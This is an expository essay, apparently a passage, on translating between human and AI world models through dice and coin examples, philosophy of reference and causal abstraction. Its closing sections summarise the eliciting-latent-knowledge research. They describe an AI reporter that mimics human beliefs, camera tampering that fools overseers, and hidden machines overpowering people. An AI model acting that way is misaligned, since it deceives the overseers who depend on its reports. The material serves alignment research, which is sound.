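Suppose a rival describes the device as having a weighted die that lands only on 1 or 6, each half the time. The number 1 is odd and low, and 6 is even and high, so only the pairs (odd, low) and (even, high) are possible. "Even" then translates to "high" with certainty, and the human's and AI's concepts coincide.

Both models remain exact, and the frequencies are the same as for a fair die, but at most one of the two descriptions can be true of the device. One even throw that the human sees as low would refute the rival description, but someone would have to compare the two observations to notice.

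The disagreement can be even greater. A device might toss two fair coins at every step, with the human seeing only one and the AI only the other. The coins always match in one possible world and always differ in another.

| | Coins always match | Coins always differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human's model | heads half the time, independent of the past | heads half the time, independent of the past |
| AI's model | heads half the time, independent of the past | heads half the time, independent of the past |
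| Possible pairs | (heads, heads), (tails, tails) | (heads, tails), (tails, heads) |
| The AI's "heads" means that the human sees | heads | tails |

The two models are the same in both worlds, but the translations are opposite. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the human and the AI each see any particular sequence of $n$ tosses with probability $1/2^n$ in either world. We couldn't tell which translation is right even with a perfect record of everything the human has ever seen and a perfect copy of the AI's model.

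Here everyone knows what heads looks like on each coin, but the models leave out how the coins relate to each other. This problem differs from the swapped maps in the previous section, where it was unclear which state of the device counted as "high".

Mathematicians who study how systems change over time call such relations joinings. De la Rue's *An introduction to joinings in ergodic theory* defines a joining of two systems as a probability distribution over pairs of their states that reproduces each system's own probabilities and does not change as both systems run. At least one joining always exists, because we can treat the systems as independent. The matching coins, the differing coins and independent coins are three joinings of the same pair of systems. When the coins are independent, the AI's "heads" gives no information about the human's coin.

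There are also joinings in between. If the coins match with probability $q$ at each step, independently of the past, the AI's "heads" translates to the human's "heads" with probability $q$. Since $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the two models do not constrain the translation. If we know that the coins either always match or always differ, one comparison is enough to determine which. Otherwise, estimating $q$ takes many comparisons.

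At the other extreme, De la Rue describes pairs of systems that are disjoint, meaning that independence is their only joining. For example, a system that never changes is disjoint from any ergodic system, that is, one that cannot be split into separate parts that never mix. For disjoint pairs, the two models determine the translation, but it is useless because neither system's state gives any information about the other's.

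### Predicting the next pair

The pairs contain everything we need to translate the present state. Whether they are also enough to predict the next state depends on whether the device behaves randomly.

Suppose someone turns the die upside down at every step. Opposite faces of a standard die add up to 7, so 1 swaps with 6, 2 with 5, and 3 with 4. Low and high always swap, as do odd and even, so the human and the AI can each predict their own next state with certainty. Together, their predictions give the next pair of states; for example, (even, low) must become (odd, high).

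The same is true of any deterministic system. Let $F$ be the rule that takes each low-level state to the next, and let $F_A$ and $F_H$ be the rules in the two models. If both models are exact, then

$$\tau_A(F(s)) = F_A(\tau_A(s)), \qquad \tau_H(F(s)) = F_H(\tau_H(s))$$

The pair $(a,h)$ therefore always becomes $(F_A(a), F_H(h))$, whatever else is true of the low-level state. The new pair is also jointly possible, because the low-level state $F(s)$ produces it. The pairs form a sufficient low-level description with their own update rule, and each abstraction map returns one member of the pair. Similarly, if both models correctly predict the result of an intervention with certainty, their predictions together form the new pair.

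De la Rue proves the corresponding result for joinings. If two systems are both exact simplifications of a third, the pairs of their states also form an exact simplification of the third. *Multiple recurrence and the structure of probability-preserving systems* (2010) makes a similar point about information, that the combined information from two exact simplifications of a system is itself an exact simplification of that system.

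The argument fails for random systems because each model then predicts only the probabilities of its own next state. As in the coin example, these two sets of probabilities do not determine how often a given state of one model occurs together with a given state of the other.

We can turn the difference between the two coin worlds into a hidden part of a single device. Suppose the device has a switch, set to "match" or "differ", that determines whether the two coins will land the same way on the next toss. After each toss, the device sets the switch at random for the next one. A full low-level state consists of the two coins on the table and the position of the switch.

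Both models remain exact, because the human's next coin and the AI's next coin each have probability 1/2 of being heads, whatever the coins show now and wherever the switch is. But the current pair of coins doesn't reveal the switch's position. Someone who could see that the switch was on "match" would know that the AI's next "heads" will mean the human's "heads", but the current pair alone justifies a probability of at most 1/2 for this translation.

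The standard test for such cases applies to Markov chains, random systems in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Merging a chain's states into groups produces another Markov chain if all the states within a group have the same probability of moving to each group. Mathematicians call this property lumpability, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates it with a chain for the weather in the Land of Oz. Rainy and snowy days there are equally likely to be followed by another day of rain or snow, so we can merge them into "bad weather".

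The human's and the AI's groupings of the device's states both pass this test. The grouping into pairs fails because states in which both coins show heads always lead to matching coins when the switch is on "match" and never do when it is on "differ".

A system often has several exact simplifications that cut across each other. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that a Markov chain can have several valid groupings of its states, which in general are not refinements of each other, and that most groupings do not produce another Markov chain. The switch shows that combining two valid groupings can produce an invalid one.

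De la Rue's result still holds for the coins, because ergodic theorists represent a random process by its whole sequence of outcomes, past and future. Comparing two complete sequences therefore reveals every match and difference, including those that have not happened yet. A person at the device cannot make this comparison, because they have only the past outcomes.

If the switch follows a pattern, past pairs can make up for leaving it out of the description. Suppose the coins match twice, then differ twice, and keep repeating this. The latest pair alone leaves the next one uncertain, since a match can be the first of two or the second. The last two pairs determine it, because two matches in a row are always followed by a difference, and a difference then a match is always followed by another match. But if the device sets the switch at random each time, past pairs don't help, and only a description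 that includes the switch can do better than 1/2.

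## Is there a neutral lowest level, and do the two models need one?

Every translation so far has started from a description of the device, such as six faces and two lamps, that people wrote using their own concepts. Some philosophers argue that every description depends on someone's concepts and that there is no neutral description underneath. If they are right, it is unclear what a human and an AI would share at the bottom of the span.

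### Can anything lie outside every scheme?

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories through which people make sense of the world. Many philosophers have thought that two peoples could have schemes so different that neither could translate the other's language. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense, and neither does the idea of an unorganised reality beneath all schemes. His argument against a wholly alien scheme has five steps:

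1. Two languages express different schemes only if nobody can translate one into the other.
2. To count an untranslatable language as a scheme at all, we have to relate it to something outside all schemes, such as nature or experience. Philosophers say either that schemes organise this thing or that they fit it.
3. Organising requires parts. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but nobody can organise the closet itself apart from its contents. A language that organises nature must therefore pick out things in nature, and if we can say which things, it is a language much like ours.
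4. Fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true. A different scheme would then be a language whose sentences are mostly true but which we cannot translate.
5. We have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. We know what it takes for "Snow is white" to be true because we can use the sentence ourselves, and we know it for a foreign sentence only by translating it.

Davidson concludes that no neutral reality can serve as a ground for comparing conceptual schemes. He also rejects the conclusion that everyone shares a single scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

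The fifth step is the most disputed. In reply, Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not translate much of what adults say, but what the adults say could still be true, and we might be in their position relative to more intelligent beings. An AI could put us in this position. Its success at controlling a device could be good evidence that it has a world model, even if nobody could translate the model's states.

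Whether or not the fifth step holds, Davidson's attack does not apply to the low-level description of the die, because that description already contains objects, namely a die and two lamps. Davidson allows that one language can have a simple predicate that no predicate in another language matches, and he says we can make sense of such a gap when the two languages share an ontology that picks out the same objects. The human's "high" is such a predicate. Nothing in the AI's vocabulary covers exactly 4, 5 and 6, and we can say so because we can list the faces.

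Davidson's argument limits the construction. The span needs a description of the system, because without one the two maps have no domain. The description must also contain things that both models sort.

Davidson adds that partial mismatches are hard to interpret. If a companion calls a passing ketch a "yawl" (both are two-masted sailing boats), they may have misjudged where the smaller mast stands, or they may use the word differently. He argues that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are right about most things, and that no general principle then decides whether a remaining difference lies in their beliefs or in their concepts. Similarly, if an AI is in the state we label "even" when the die shows 5, it may have misread the die, or "even" may be a poor label for the state. We would choose whichever reading made the rest of its behaviour easier to explain.

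### Dough and cookie cutters

Hilary Putnam made a related argument in 1987. One person counts three objects in our device, the die and the two lamps. Another also counts every combination of them as an object and gets seven, adding the three pairs and the one group of three.

Putnam denied that the world settles who is right. A natural reply is that the world is like dough, which the two people cut with different cookie cutters, but Putnam answered that this works only if we can say what the parts of the dough are. If we list the die and the lamps, we have adopted the first person's way of counting, and if we include the combinations, we have adopted the second person's. Any answer uses somebody's way of counting, so no neutral description remains.

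However, the two ways of counting make no difference to translating states. The state of the three objects determines the state of all seven, and vice versa, so the second description is a one-to-one recoding of the first and gives the same translation. Putnam may be right that there is no fact about how many objects there are, but the AI and the human don't need to agree on a number to translate.

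A critic of the span also cannot simply combine Putnam's argument with Davidson's. Evan Thompson argues in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* that Putnam's position commits him to the idea of a conceptual scheme. Putnam needs several schemes that describe the world equally well, while Davidson denies that we can make sense of there being several.

### What do the words at the lowest level refer to?

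W. V. Quine argues from two premises about reference, the relation between words and the things they stand for. The first is that our evidence about what people's words refer to comes from their behaviour, above all from which sentences they accept. The second is that we can always reassign the references without changing which sentences are true, by replacing each object with another, one for one, and reinterpreting the predicates to match.

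For example, opposite faces of the die add up to 7, so we can read every statement about the top face as a statement about the bottom face. "The die shows 4" then means that the face on the table is 3. Every true statement stays true, and setting the die to 4 is the same act as putting the 3 face down, so nothing a person says or does with the die shows which face they mean.

Quine concluded that words refer to things only relative to a background language into which we translate them. We could then ask what the words of the background language refer to, which would require another background language, and so on. In practice, we stop by taking the words of our own language at face value.

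This freedom is harmless if both abstraction maps use the same reading of the low-level description. Whether "4" names the top face or stands for a 3 on the bottom, the human's map sends it to "high" and the AI's map sends it to "even". But if the numbers refer to the top face in the human's map and the bottom face in the AI's map, the AI's map sends a 4 on top to "odd", and the translation reverses.

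Quine's freedom of reassignment also exists in the coarse models, where it causes more trouble. The swapped map, for example, exchanges "high" with "low" and "on" with "off", and only labelled cases or an asymmetry in the device could show which state was which.

### Realist replies

Realists answer that the world has a structure of its own, which descriptions can match or miss. For Theodore Sider, a good description must be true and must also divide things where the world does. He imagines a world that is red on one side of a boundary and blue on the other, inhabited by people whose two colour words divide it along a diagonal instead. Everything these people say could be true, and they would still miss something about their world. To find which concepts match the world's structure, Sider recommends looking at those our best theories cannot do without.

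David Lewis had used a similar idea to argue against reassigning references. In his view, some properties are more natural than others, and a word refers to the most natural property that fits how people use it. This would rule out many strange interpretations, such as a map that treats 1, 4 and 5 as one category for no reason. It would not rule out swapping "high" and "low", because the swapped map uses the same two groups of faces as the original and is just as natural.

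Structural realists claim only that science gets the relations between things right, even when it is wrong about what the things are. John Worrall argued for this in 1989 using Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light. Fresnel thought of light as vibrations in an elastic ether. Maxwell's theory later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field but kept the equations. On this view, a low-level description could support translation even if its objects turned out not to exist, as long as its relations were correct.

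The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty in 1928. Claiming only that the things in the world stand in some relations with a given structure is almost empty, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to have that structure. Sutter and colleagues proved a closely related theorem, that unrestricted alignment maps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Structural realists therefore need to say which relations they mean. Causal relations are a good candidate, because people can test them by intervening.

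Even if one of these realists is right, there may be no lowest level. Jonathan Schaffer argues that physics gives no good evidence for one. Physicists have repeatedly found smaller parts inside things they once considered basic, which is as consistent with an endless series of levels as with a final one.

### A description that both parties accept

The construction needs only a description that supports both abstraction maps and gives the right probabilities for the pairs of human and AI states, which is much less than a final description of the world. For the die, six faces and two lamps are enough.

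*Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers 2020) supports this reply. It counts two causal models with different variables as equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information about the variables they share. Suppose that C determines E directly in one model, while in another C determines D and D determines E. The models are equivalent with respect to C and E, although they differ in the number of steps in between. Beckers regards this difference as inessential because a closer look can always reveal another intermediate variable. This kind of equivalence lets people draw conclusions that will still hold when further variables are discovered, provided that the enlarged model is equivalent to the old one.

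The human and the AI have the variables of the low-level description in common. People who agree about these variables can use the same translation, whatever else they believe about the device.

Everyone could still agree on a mistaken description, though, such as the one in which only 1 and 6 come up. Under the modest reply, the description in use has to be correct about the pairs, whether or not a neutral description exists. People can test that by comparing the human's state with the AI's on the same throws.

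### Communicating through a shared coarser model

A different approach avoids the low-level description. In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, Gabriele D'Acunto and Claudio Battiloro start from the idea that every causal model is an imperfect, subjective representation, so asking for the one true causal model of a system is badly posed. They still assume that the system exists, and picture it as a planet and the agents as satellites, each of which can see the planet only from its own orbit. They distinguish their view from relativism because they question only whether a single description can capture the system.

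Two agents can communicate if their models have a common exact abstraction, which is a coarser model that each agent's model simplifies to. D'Acunto and Battiloro call this shared model the backbone. It is a common target, so the arrows run from the two agents' models into it. For an AI and a human, the transport works in three steps:

1. The AI has a probability distribution $P_A$ over the states of its own model, which may describe what it observes or what would follow from an intervention.
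2. The AI applies its abstraction map $\alpha_A$, which turns $P_A$ into a distribution over the shared model's states. Everything that the shared model does not distinguish disappears here.
3. The human applies an extension map $\beta_H$, which turns that distribution into one over the human's own states. The result has to be faithful, in the sense that simplifying it again with the human's map $\alpha_H$ gives back the distribution that came from the AI.

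In symbols, the human receives

$$P_{A \to H} = \beta_H(\alpha_A(P_A)), \qquad \text{where } \alpha_H(P_{A \to H}) = \alpha_A(P_A)$$

Many distributions over the human's states usually satisfy the condition, so the extension map has to choose one. D'Acunto and Battiloro point out that nothing guarantees a perfect reconstruction.

In a new pair of agents, the AI distinguishes 2 from "1 or 3", and the human distinguishes 1 from "2 or 3". Both treat 4, 5 and 6 as one state, "high". Neither model refines the other, but both simplify to a model with the two states "low" and "high". If the human divides "low" between 1 and "2 or 3" in the usual proportions, the fair die gives the following translations.

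| The AI's state | Probability of the human's "2 or 3", through the six faces | Probability of the human's "2 or 3", through "low or high" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 or 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| high | 0 | 0 |

The route through the faces gives a definite translation of 2, while the route through the shared model gives only "low". But the route through the shared model needs less information. The human can divide up "low" using only the frequencies in their own model, whereas the route through the faces requires knowing how often the human's states and the AI's states occur together.

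This approach fails for the original pair of models. If each agent's state must determine the coarser category, the grouping must keep 1, 3 and 5 together and 2, 4 and 6 together for the AI, and 1, 2 and 3 together for the human. All six faces therefore end up in one category. The shared model has a single state and conveys no information about the number. When the AI's state is "even", the human still has only their own estimate of a one-half chance that the number is high.

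The formal definition allows a worse alternative, because it only requires that both models simplify to the same third model. Since the human's and the AI's models have the same form, both map onto a shared model with one two-valued number and one lamp. If "even" and "high" map to the same value in that model, the AI's "even" is translated with certainty as the human's "high", which is one of the wrong matches that score best under de Blanc's method. To rule out this match, someone has to know that the shared variable stands for the same feature of the device in both models, a fact about the system that neither model contains.

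D'Acunto and Battiloro argue that some relative treatment is unavoidable. Even if one agent could send another everything it knew, the receiver would have to express the message in its own variables, so any protocol needs a translation step. They add that any protocol that uses causal abstraction for this step is an instance of their framework. Their argument shows that translation is necessary, but it does not have to pass through a coarser model. The span also translates through causal abstraction, but its two arrows lead out of the shared model instead of into it.

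The word "span" can be confusing here, because ontology engineers, who build and merge formal vocabularies for databases, usually use it for what we have called a common target. Their span is a small vocabulary that two larger ones share. For example, two hospitals might share the terms "patient" and "drug", with arrows from each shared term to the matching term in each hospital's vocabulary. Both sets of arrows lead out of the shared vocabulary, so it is a span of vocabularies. For states, the arrows point the other way, because a full record from either hospital can be reduced to a record that uses only the shared terms.

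### Loss along a chain of agents

Agents with no shared model can still communicate through intermediaries. In an example from D'Acunto and Battiloro, agents A and B share a model with a single variable, X, and agents B and C share another with a single variable, Y. X depends on A1 and A2 for A, and on B1, B2 and B3 for B. Y depends on B3, B4 and B5 for B, and on C1 and C2 for C.

Their example uses linear maps and normal distributions, but single numbers show the effect more simply. Suppose X is the sum of A's two variables, A1 and A2, and also the sum of B's three variables, B1, B2 and B3. Y equals B3 and is also the sum of C's two variables. Each agent divides a change in a sum equally among its parts. If A1 and A2 rise by a total of 9, X rises by 9, and B attributes a rise of 3 to each of its variables. Y then rises by 3, and C attributes a rise of 1.5 to each of its variables. If A1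 rises by 5 and A2 falls by 5, X does not change, so neither B nor C learns of the change.

The account of a change that C receives depends on the intermediary. If a fourth agent also connects A to C but shares different variables with them, C can get a different account of the same change through that agent. The two accounts may conflict even if every agent has applied its maps correctly.

The agents agree as a whole if, for every linked pair, both agents' distributions simplify to the same distribution in the shared model. D'Acunto and Battiloro hold that features of the whole system emerge only from such agreement. In their example of a falling share price, analysts blame the market's mood, managers blame poor earnings, large investors worry about regulation, and small shareholders point to panic on social media. No single account explains the whole fall, and the agents reach a unified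 one only if their accounts agree wherever they overlap.

Davidson considered an objection to his own argument based on a chain like this, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replied that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian, and we would know this only through our own translation of what the Saturnian told us. Agent C is in a similar position because it receives A's knowledge only in B's version.

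### Private findings do not determine the shared model

D'Acunto and Battiloro's transport assumes that the agents already have a shared model. Fabrizio Russo and Mark Somers proved in *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (August 2026) that, in a basic case, agents cannot work out that model from what each of them knows.

In their example, a policymaker wants to know whether better teachers can make up for growing up in a disadvantaged neighbourhood. One agent has studied teachers and found that a year with a teacher one standard deviation better raises adult earnings by about 1.3 percent. Another has studied neighbourhoods and found that each childhood year in a county one standard deviation better raises adult earnings by about 0.5 percent. These findings come from published research and can both be correct, but neither describes what happens when someone changes the teacher and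 the neighbourhood together.

The simplest version has two kinds of teacher and two kinds of neighbourhood. The table gives three invented possibilities for a child's chance of high earnings.

| Teacher | Neighbourhood | Effects add up | Advantages reinforce each other | Teachers compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | disadvantaged | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| ordinary | advantaged | 40% | 20% | 60% |
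| better | disadvantaged | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| better | advantaged | 60% | 80% | 40% |

If half the children live in each kind of neighbourhood, the teacher study reports 30 percent for ordinary teachers and 50 percent for better ones in all three cases. If half have each kind of teacher, the neighbourhood study also reports 30 and 50 percent in all three. But for a child in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, a better teacher raises the chance by 20 points in the first case, lowers it by 20 in the second, and raises it by 60 in the third.

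With continuous quantities, the gap is a hidden interaction term. Let $T$ be teacher quality and $N$ neighbourhood quality, each with an average of zero, and let earnings be

$$X = \alpha T + \beta N + \gamma T N + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The teacher study averages over neighbourhoods, so the term $\gamma TN$ contributes $\gamma T$ times the average of $N$, which is zero. The study finds $\alpha$ and learns nothing about $\gamma$. The neighbourhood study finds $\beta$ and misses $\gamma$ for the same reason. If $\gamma$ is negative, better teachers help most in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and if it is positive, they help most in advantaged ones.

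The theorem generalises this construction. Start from any joint model $Q_0$ that agrees with both reports. Choose a function $u$ of the first cause and a function $v$ of the second, each with an average of zero, and a change $S$ that moves some probability from certain outcomes to others without altering the total. Then, for any small number $t$,

$$Q_t(\cdot \mid T, N) = Q_0(\cdot \mid T, N) + t\,u(T)\,v(N)\,S(\cdot)$$

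is another joint model. Each report averages over one of the causes, which makes $u$ or $v$ vanish, so every $Q_t$ gives the same two reports. Different values of $t$ give different predictions for at least one joint intervention. Infinitely many joint models are therefore compatible with what the two agents know.

The proof makes three weak assumptions. At least one joint model fits both reports, each cause varies, and, within some range of the two causes, no outcome in a certain set becomes impossible. Without the third assumption, the added term could produce negative probabilities. The theorem covers only two causes of a common outcome, where each agent averages over the other's cause. Russo and Somers do not claim that every shared model is undetermined, and they note that models of successive steps in a process can often be combined without this problem.

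In this case, the two reports don't determine the joint model, which is more detailed than either of them. It describes both causes at once, and each report follows from it by averaging, so its arrows point outwards, as in a span. D'Acunto and Battiloro's shared model is coarser than each agent's own. Either agent can derive such a model from what it knows, once it knows which map to apply, but the model isn't enough to answer the policymaker's question. That takes a joint description, which the agents' separate knowledge doesn't determine, just as an accurate model of each coin doesn't determine whether the two coins matched.

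### The condition that removes the interaction

The ambiguity disappears if the two causes contribute separately to the outcome, so that

$$X = f_T(T) + f_N(N) + \varepsilon$$

Russo and Somers call this additive separability. The average outcome of a joint intervention is then the sum of the two effects plus the average noise, with no interaction term.

The agents also need to exchange the functions $f_T$ and $f_N$, which describe how earnings respond to each cause. It is not enough for each agent to subtract the effect of its own cause from earnings and report how much variation remains. Suppose the first agent's cause has the effect $z$ in one additive model and $(z^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$ in another. If the cause follows a standard normal distribution, both effects have variance 1, so the agents find the same remaining variances under either model. But when the cause is set to −2, the first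 model predicts a fall of 2 and the second a rise of about 2.1.

If the effects add, the policymaker can use these functions to calculate an answer. Growing up for eighteen years in a neighbourhood one standard deviation worse than average lowers adult earnings by about 18 × 0.5 = 9 percent. A teacher one standard deviation better adds 1.3 percent a year, so making up the loss takes about seven years with such teachers. Teachers about half a standard deviation better in each of 13 school years would have the same effect.

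This answer depends on the assumption that effects are additive. Russo and Somers defend that assumption for education on the grounds that researchers in both fields usually model effects this way and that schools and neighbourhoods are separate institutions. They acknowledge that interactions can exist. Someone could test for them with data that record teachers, neighbourhoods and earnings for the same children, which would amount to a low-level description of the part of the world both studies cover. For the human and the AI, the equivalent is a record of throws that includes both agents' states.

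### Several detailed models in one coarse model

Agents often know different parts of a system, and know them at different levels of detail. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends causal abstraction to this situation. An ordinary abstraction map has to account for every variable of the coarse model, but an embedding may account for only some of them. Several detailed models can therefore each map to part of the same coarse model.

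Their example is a forest that two groups of researchers have modeled. One group's model covers human hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes. The other's covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarse model contains humans, predators, deer and squirrels. The first group's map to it leaves out the berries. The second group's map adds wolves and eagles to get predators, and adds the two species of deer to get deer. Neither detailed model covers the whole coarse model, but together they do.

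Each embedding must pass a version of the exactness test restricted to the variables it covers. The coarse model must also preserve which variables affect one another, although it may add intermediate steps. A coarse model that meets these conditions for all the detailed models combines them consistently.

But it may not be the only one. Schooltink and Zennaro consider one detailed model in which X affects Y and another in which Y affects Z. Both can embed exactly in a coarse model of X, Y and Z without determining how Z depends on X and Y together, because neither detailed model includes both X and Z. They conjecture that the combination is unique if at least one of the embeddings constrains every causal link in the coarse model, including links due to hidden common causes. Russo and Somers found the same kind of gap, and the remedy is again for somebody to have studied the relevant variables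 together.

Embeddings also make it possible to combine data. Schooltink and Zennaro simulated 2,000 observations for one group and 4,000 for the other, converted both to the coarse variables, and estimated how the numbers of deer and squirrels vary together. The error, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, was 0.34 with the first dataset, 0.77 with the second, and 0.22 with both combined.

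They also used the combined data to study a harder question, how hunters and predators vary together. No observation included both, so an algorithm filled in each missing value from the most similar observations. Any relationship between hunters and predators in the result depends on the assumption that forests with similar numbers of deer and squirrels are also similar in the missing variable.

In the simulation, both datasets came from a single causal model of the forest with seven variables, including wolves, eagles, both species of deer and the berries. The two groups' numbers fit together because they came from this model, but neither group needed to know it to convert its data. Checking the estimate for hunters and predators, however, would require the seven-variable model or a forest where people had counted both.

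## Can shared observations stand in for the underlying system?

A human and an AI often have the same observations, such as the video from one camera, even when nobody has a detailed description of the world that produced them. If each has a model that predicts the video, people could try to translate between the models using only the video, without a low-level description. This works for some concepts but fails for others, including some that are important for supervising an AI.

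### Two models of one video

In 2021 ARC founder Paul Christiano worked out how such a translation can go wrong. In his set-up, the human's model has a set $S_H$ of possible courses of events, a probability distribution $P_H$ over them, and a function $O_H$ that gives the video each one would produce. The AI's model has the same form, with its own $S_A$, $P_A$ and $O_A$. The sets $S_H$ and $S_A$ can be very different. For example, the human might think in terms of solid objects, so that "how many objects are in the bag?" has a clear answer, while the AI tracks small parts that can belong to an object at one moment and move freely at the next. The two models share only the set $\Omega$ of possible videos.

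$$S_A \xrightarrow{\;O_A\;} \Omega \xleftarrow{\;O_H\;} S_H$$

Both arrows point into the videos, so the videos are a common target, like the shared coarser model in the previous section. Unlike a low-level state in a span, a video may determine neither agent's state, because many sequences of events can produce the same video.

Christiano compares two ways to get from an AI state to a human one. The intended map $c$ sends each AI state to the human state that describes the same events. The indirect map $c^*$ works out which video the AI state predicts, then asks what a human who saw that video would believe:

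$$c^*(s_A) = P_H\big(s_H \mid O_H(s_H) = O_A(s_A)\big)$$

Suppose that on some days a cat is in the room and the camera shows it. On some other days the room is empty, but somebody has hacked the camera to play a video of a cat. The human expects a real cat one day in ten and a hacked camera one day in a thousand. When they see a cat on the camera, they believe it is real with probability 0.1/0.101, or about 0.99.

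| AI's state | Video | Intended map $c$ | Indirect map $c^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat in the room | cat | real cat | real cat, with probability 0.99 |
| empty room, hacked camera | cat | fake cat | real cat, with probability 0.99 |

Both models distinguish a real cat from a fake one. The translation between them loses this distinction because it passes through the video, which is the same whether the cat is real or fake.

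Shared observations can rule out some wrong translations between the two models' states, but they may not be enough to identify the right one. A pair of states, one from each model, is compatible if both predict the same video. When both models are right about what the camera shows, every pair in the induced correspondence is compatible, because a low-level state produces one video and both of its descriptions must predict it. But some compatible pairs may not come from any low-level state. In the example, all four pairings of real and fake cats are compatible, but only two are correct.

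### Why an AI might learn the indirect map

Suppose people train an AI to answer questions and reward the answers they can check. The maps $c$ and $c^*$ lead to nearly the same answers whenever the video is not misleading, so the training data may not favour either. If training tends towards the simpler map, $c^*$ has an advantage, because it needs only the human's beliefs about the world and the camera, while $c$ needs a full correspondence between two sets of states, which could be very complicated.

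The comparison is closer than it looks, because an AI that answers through $c$ can use a shorter description of the human. The AI's model and $c$ together largely imply the human's model. The question is then whether $c$ takes less information to specify than the human's model does, given that the human's model and the AI's describe the same world. Christiano suspects that the human's model takes less. People plausibly learn their world models by something like a search for simple models that predict well, so a preference for simplicity favors models like theirs. There is no similar reason to expect a correspondence chosen for its own simplicity to yield a human-like model. He calls the argument shaky and hopes that $c$ may turn out to be simple after all.

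The intended map also has a drawback, since it discards whatever the human's model leaves out. If the AI tracks bacteria and the human does not, $c$ turns a detailed account of an infection into "Alice is sick". In a more alarming case, an AI builds tiny machines that could overpower people, but the humans still seem to be in control after translation.

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable, as long as nothing else had gone wrong. He reasons that events people can't understand cause harm only through consequences people can understand. For example, the machines might bias apparently random events in people's brains so that those people eventually choose to make more paperclips. An AI that knows about the bias could report the bias without explaining the machines. He therefore worries more about corrupted observations, where $c^*$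 gives the wrong answer to a question that everyone understands.

### Attempts to favour the intended map

One remedy uses the fact that $c^*$ behaves erratically near a perfect fake. If the hacker makes a small mistake, such as leaving a few frames of the real room in the video, the human notices. Under $c^*$, the perfect hack translates as "real cat" and the slightly flawed one as "hacked camera", whereas $c$ translates both as hacks. People could therefore require that small changes to the AI's state produce small changes in the translation. Christiano expresses this with transformations such as "rotate the camera slightly to the left":

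$$c(f_A(t, s_A)) \approx f_H(t, c(s_A))$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_H$ apply the transformation $t$ in the AI's model and in the human's. As in the exactness test, two sequences of operations must give the same result. Learning $f_A$ is difficult because the AI's states have no labels, and Christiano saw no way to determine what "rotate the camera" means for those states except by transferring the answer from the human's model with $c^*$.

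Another approach is to gather better observations. If AI assistants kept adding ingenious sensors, describing how the sensors work might become more complicated than $c$, and $c^*$ would lose its advantage. But people would have to ask the assistants what the new readings mean, which is again a question of translation. There may also be a limit to how many sensors anyone can add.

Another suggestion is to replace the video with a span, so that the translation goes through the unobserved real world behind both models. Christiano found the idea plausible but had no algorithm for it.

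He also considered doing without a fixed map. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill, a fixed map has to classify her as "sick" or "not sick", and it would be better for the AI to explain the nuance.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later replaced this set-up with a more concrete one. An AI operates a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts the video that each possible plan would produce and carries out the plan whose video people like best. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. The aim is to train an additional component, the "reporter", that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?"

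Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Here $c$ becomes the "direct translator", which computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. For instance, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, a function can find the diamond among those points and return its location in human terms. The map $c^*$ becomes the "human simulator", which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

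The direct translator assumes that the AI's model refines the human's. That is reasonable for a predictor with a variable for every point in space. For the AI that tracks odd and even, a direct translator could at best assign a probability to "high". Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that predicts society through alien high-level principles and never represents individual people, but they worry most about messy mismatches that don't fit neatly into levels. They use the term "ontology identification" for finding the correspondence when the AI's model is a probabilistic model of this simple kind. In 2021, they couldn't tell whether this problem was half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth.

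Correctly labelled training questions don't distinguish the two reporters, and any labelling mistake favours the human simulator, which copies it. To label harder cases, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then reveal what happened. But a reporter that reasoned better than the observers while using only human concepts would pass this test and fail when the AI used a trick that no human understood. AI assistants could help people understand more, but training may produce predictors faster than anyone can put their knowledge into human terms. People could also try to adopt the best-predicting model as their own, but it might contain no variable for "diamond".

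Other proposals penalise features of the human simulator's computation.

| What training penalises | Why this might help | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It must contain the human's whole model | A larger predictor makes direct translation more complex, while the human's model stays the same size |
| Computing time | It must reason from the video afresh for each question | Reasoning in the human's model may be quick, and translation from a huge predictor slow |
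| Use of results that the predictor computes late | It needs the final video | It can stop as soon as it can tell what people will believe |
| Working with many different predictors | It reads only actions and video, so it works with almost any predictor | It can include a check that makes it work with only one |

In the third counterexample, a competent robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At the moment of tampering, the predictor has not yet computed whether a theft will follow, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops at the first sufficient reason for "safe in fact or safe in people's eyes" will stop at this point and give the wrong answer.

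Christiano and colleagues constructed all these counterexamples as possible cases that would defeat a proposal, so they don't show how often trained systems behave this way. They look for a method that works even in the worst case, because one that works for today's systems could fail without warning in more capable ones. They thought penalising computing time was the most promising approach, provided that the training questions made human-style reasoning hard enough.

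### Concepts that must translate

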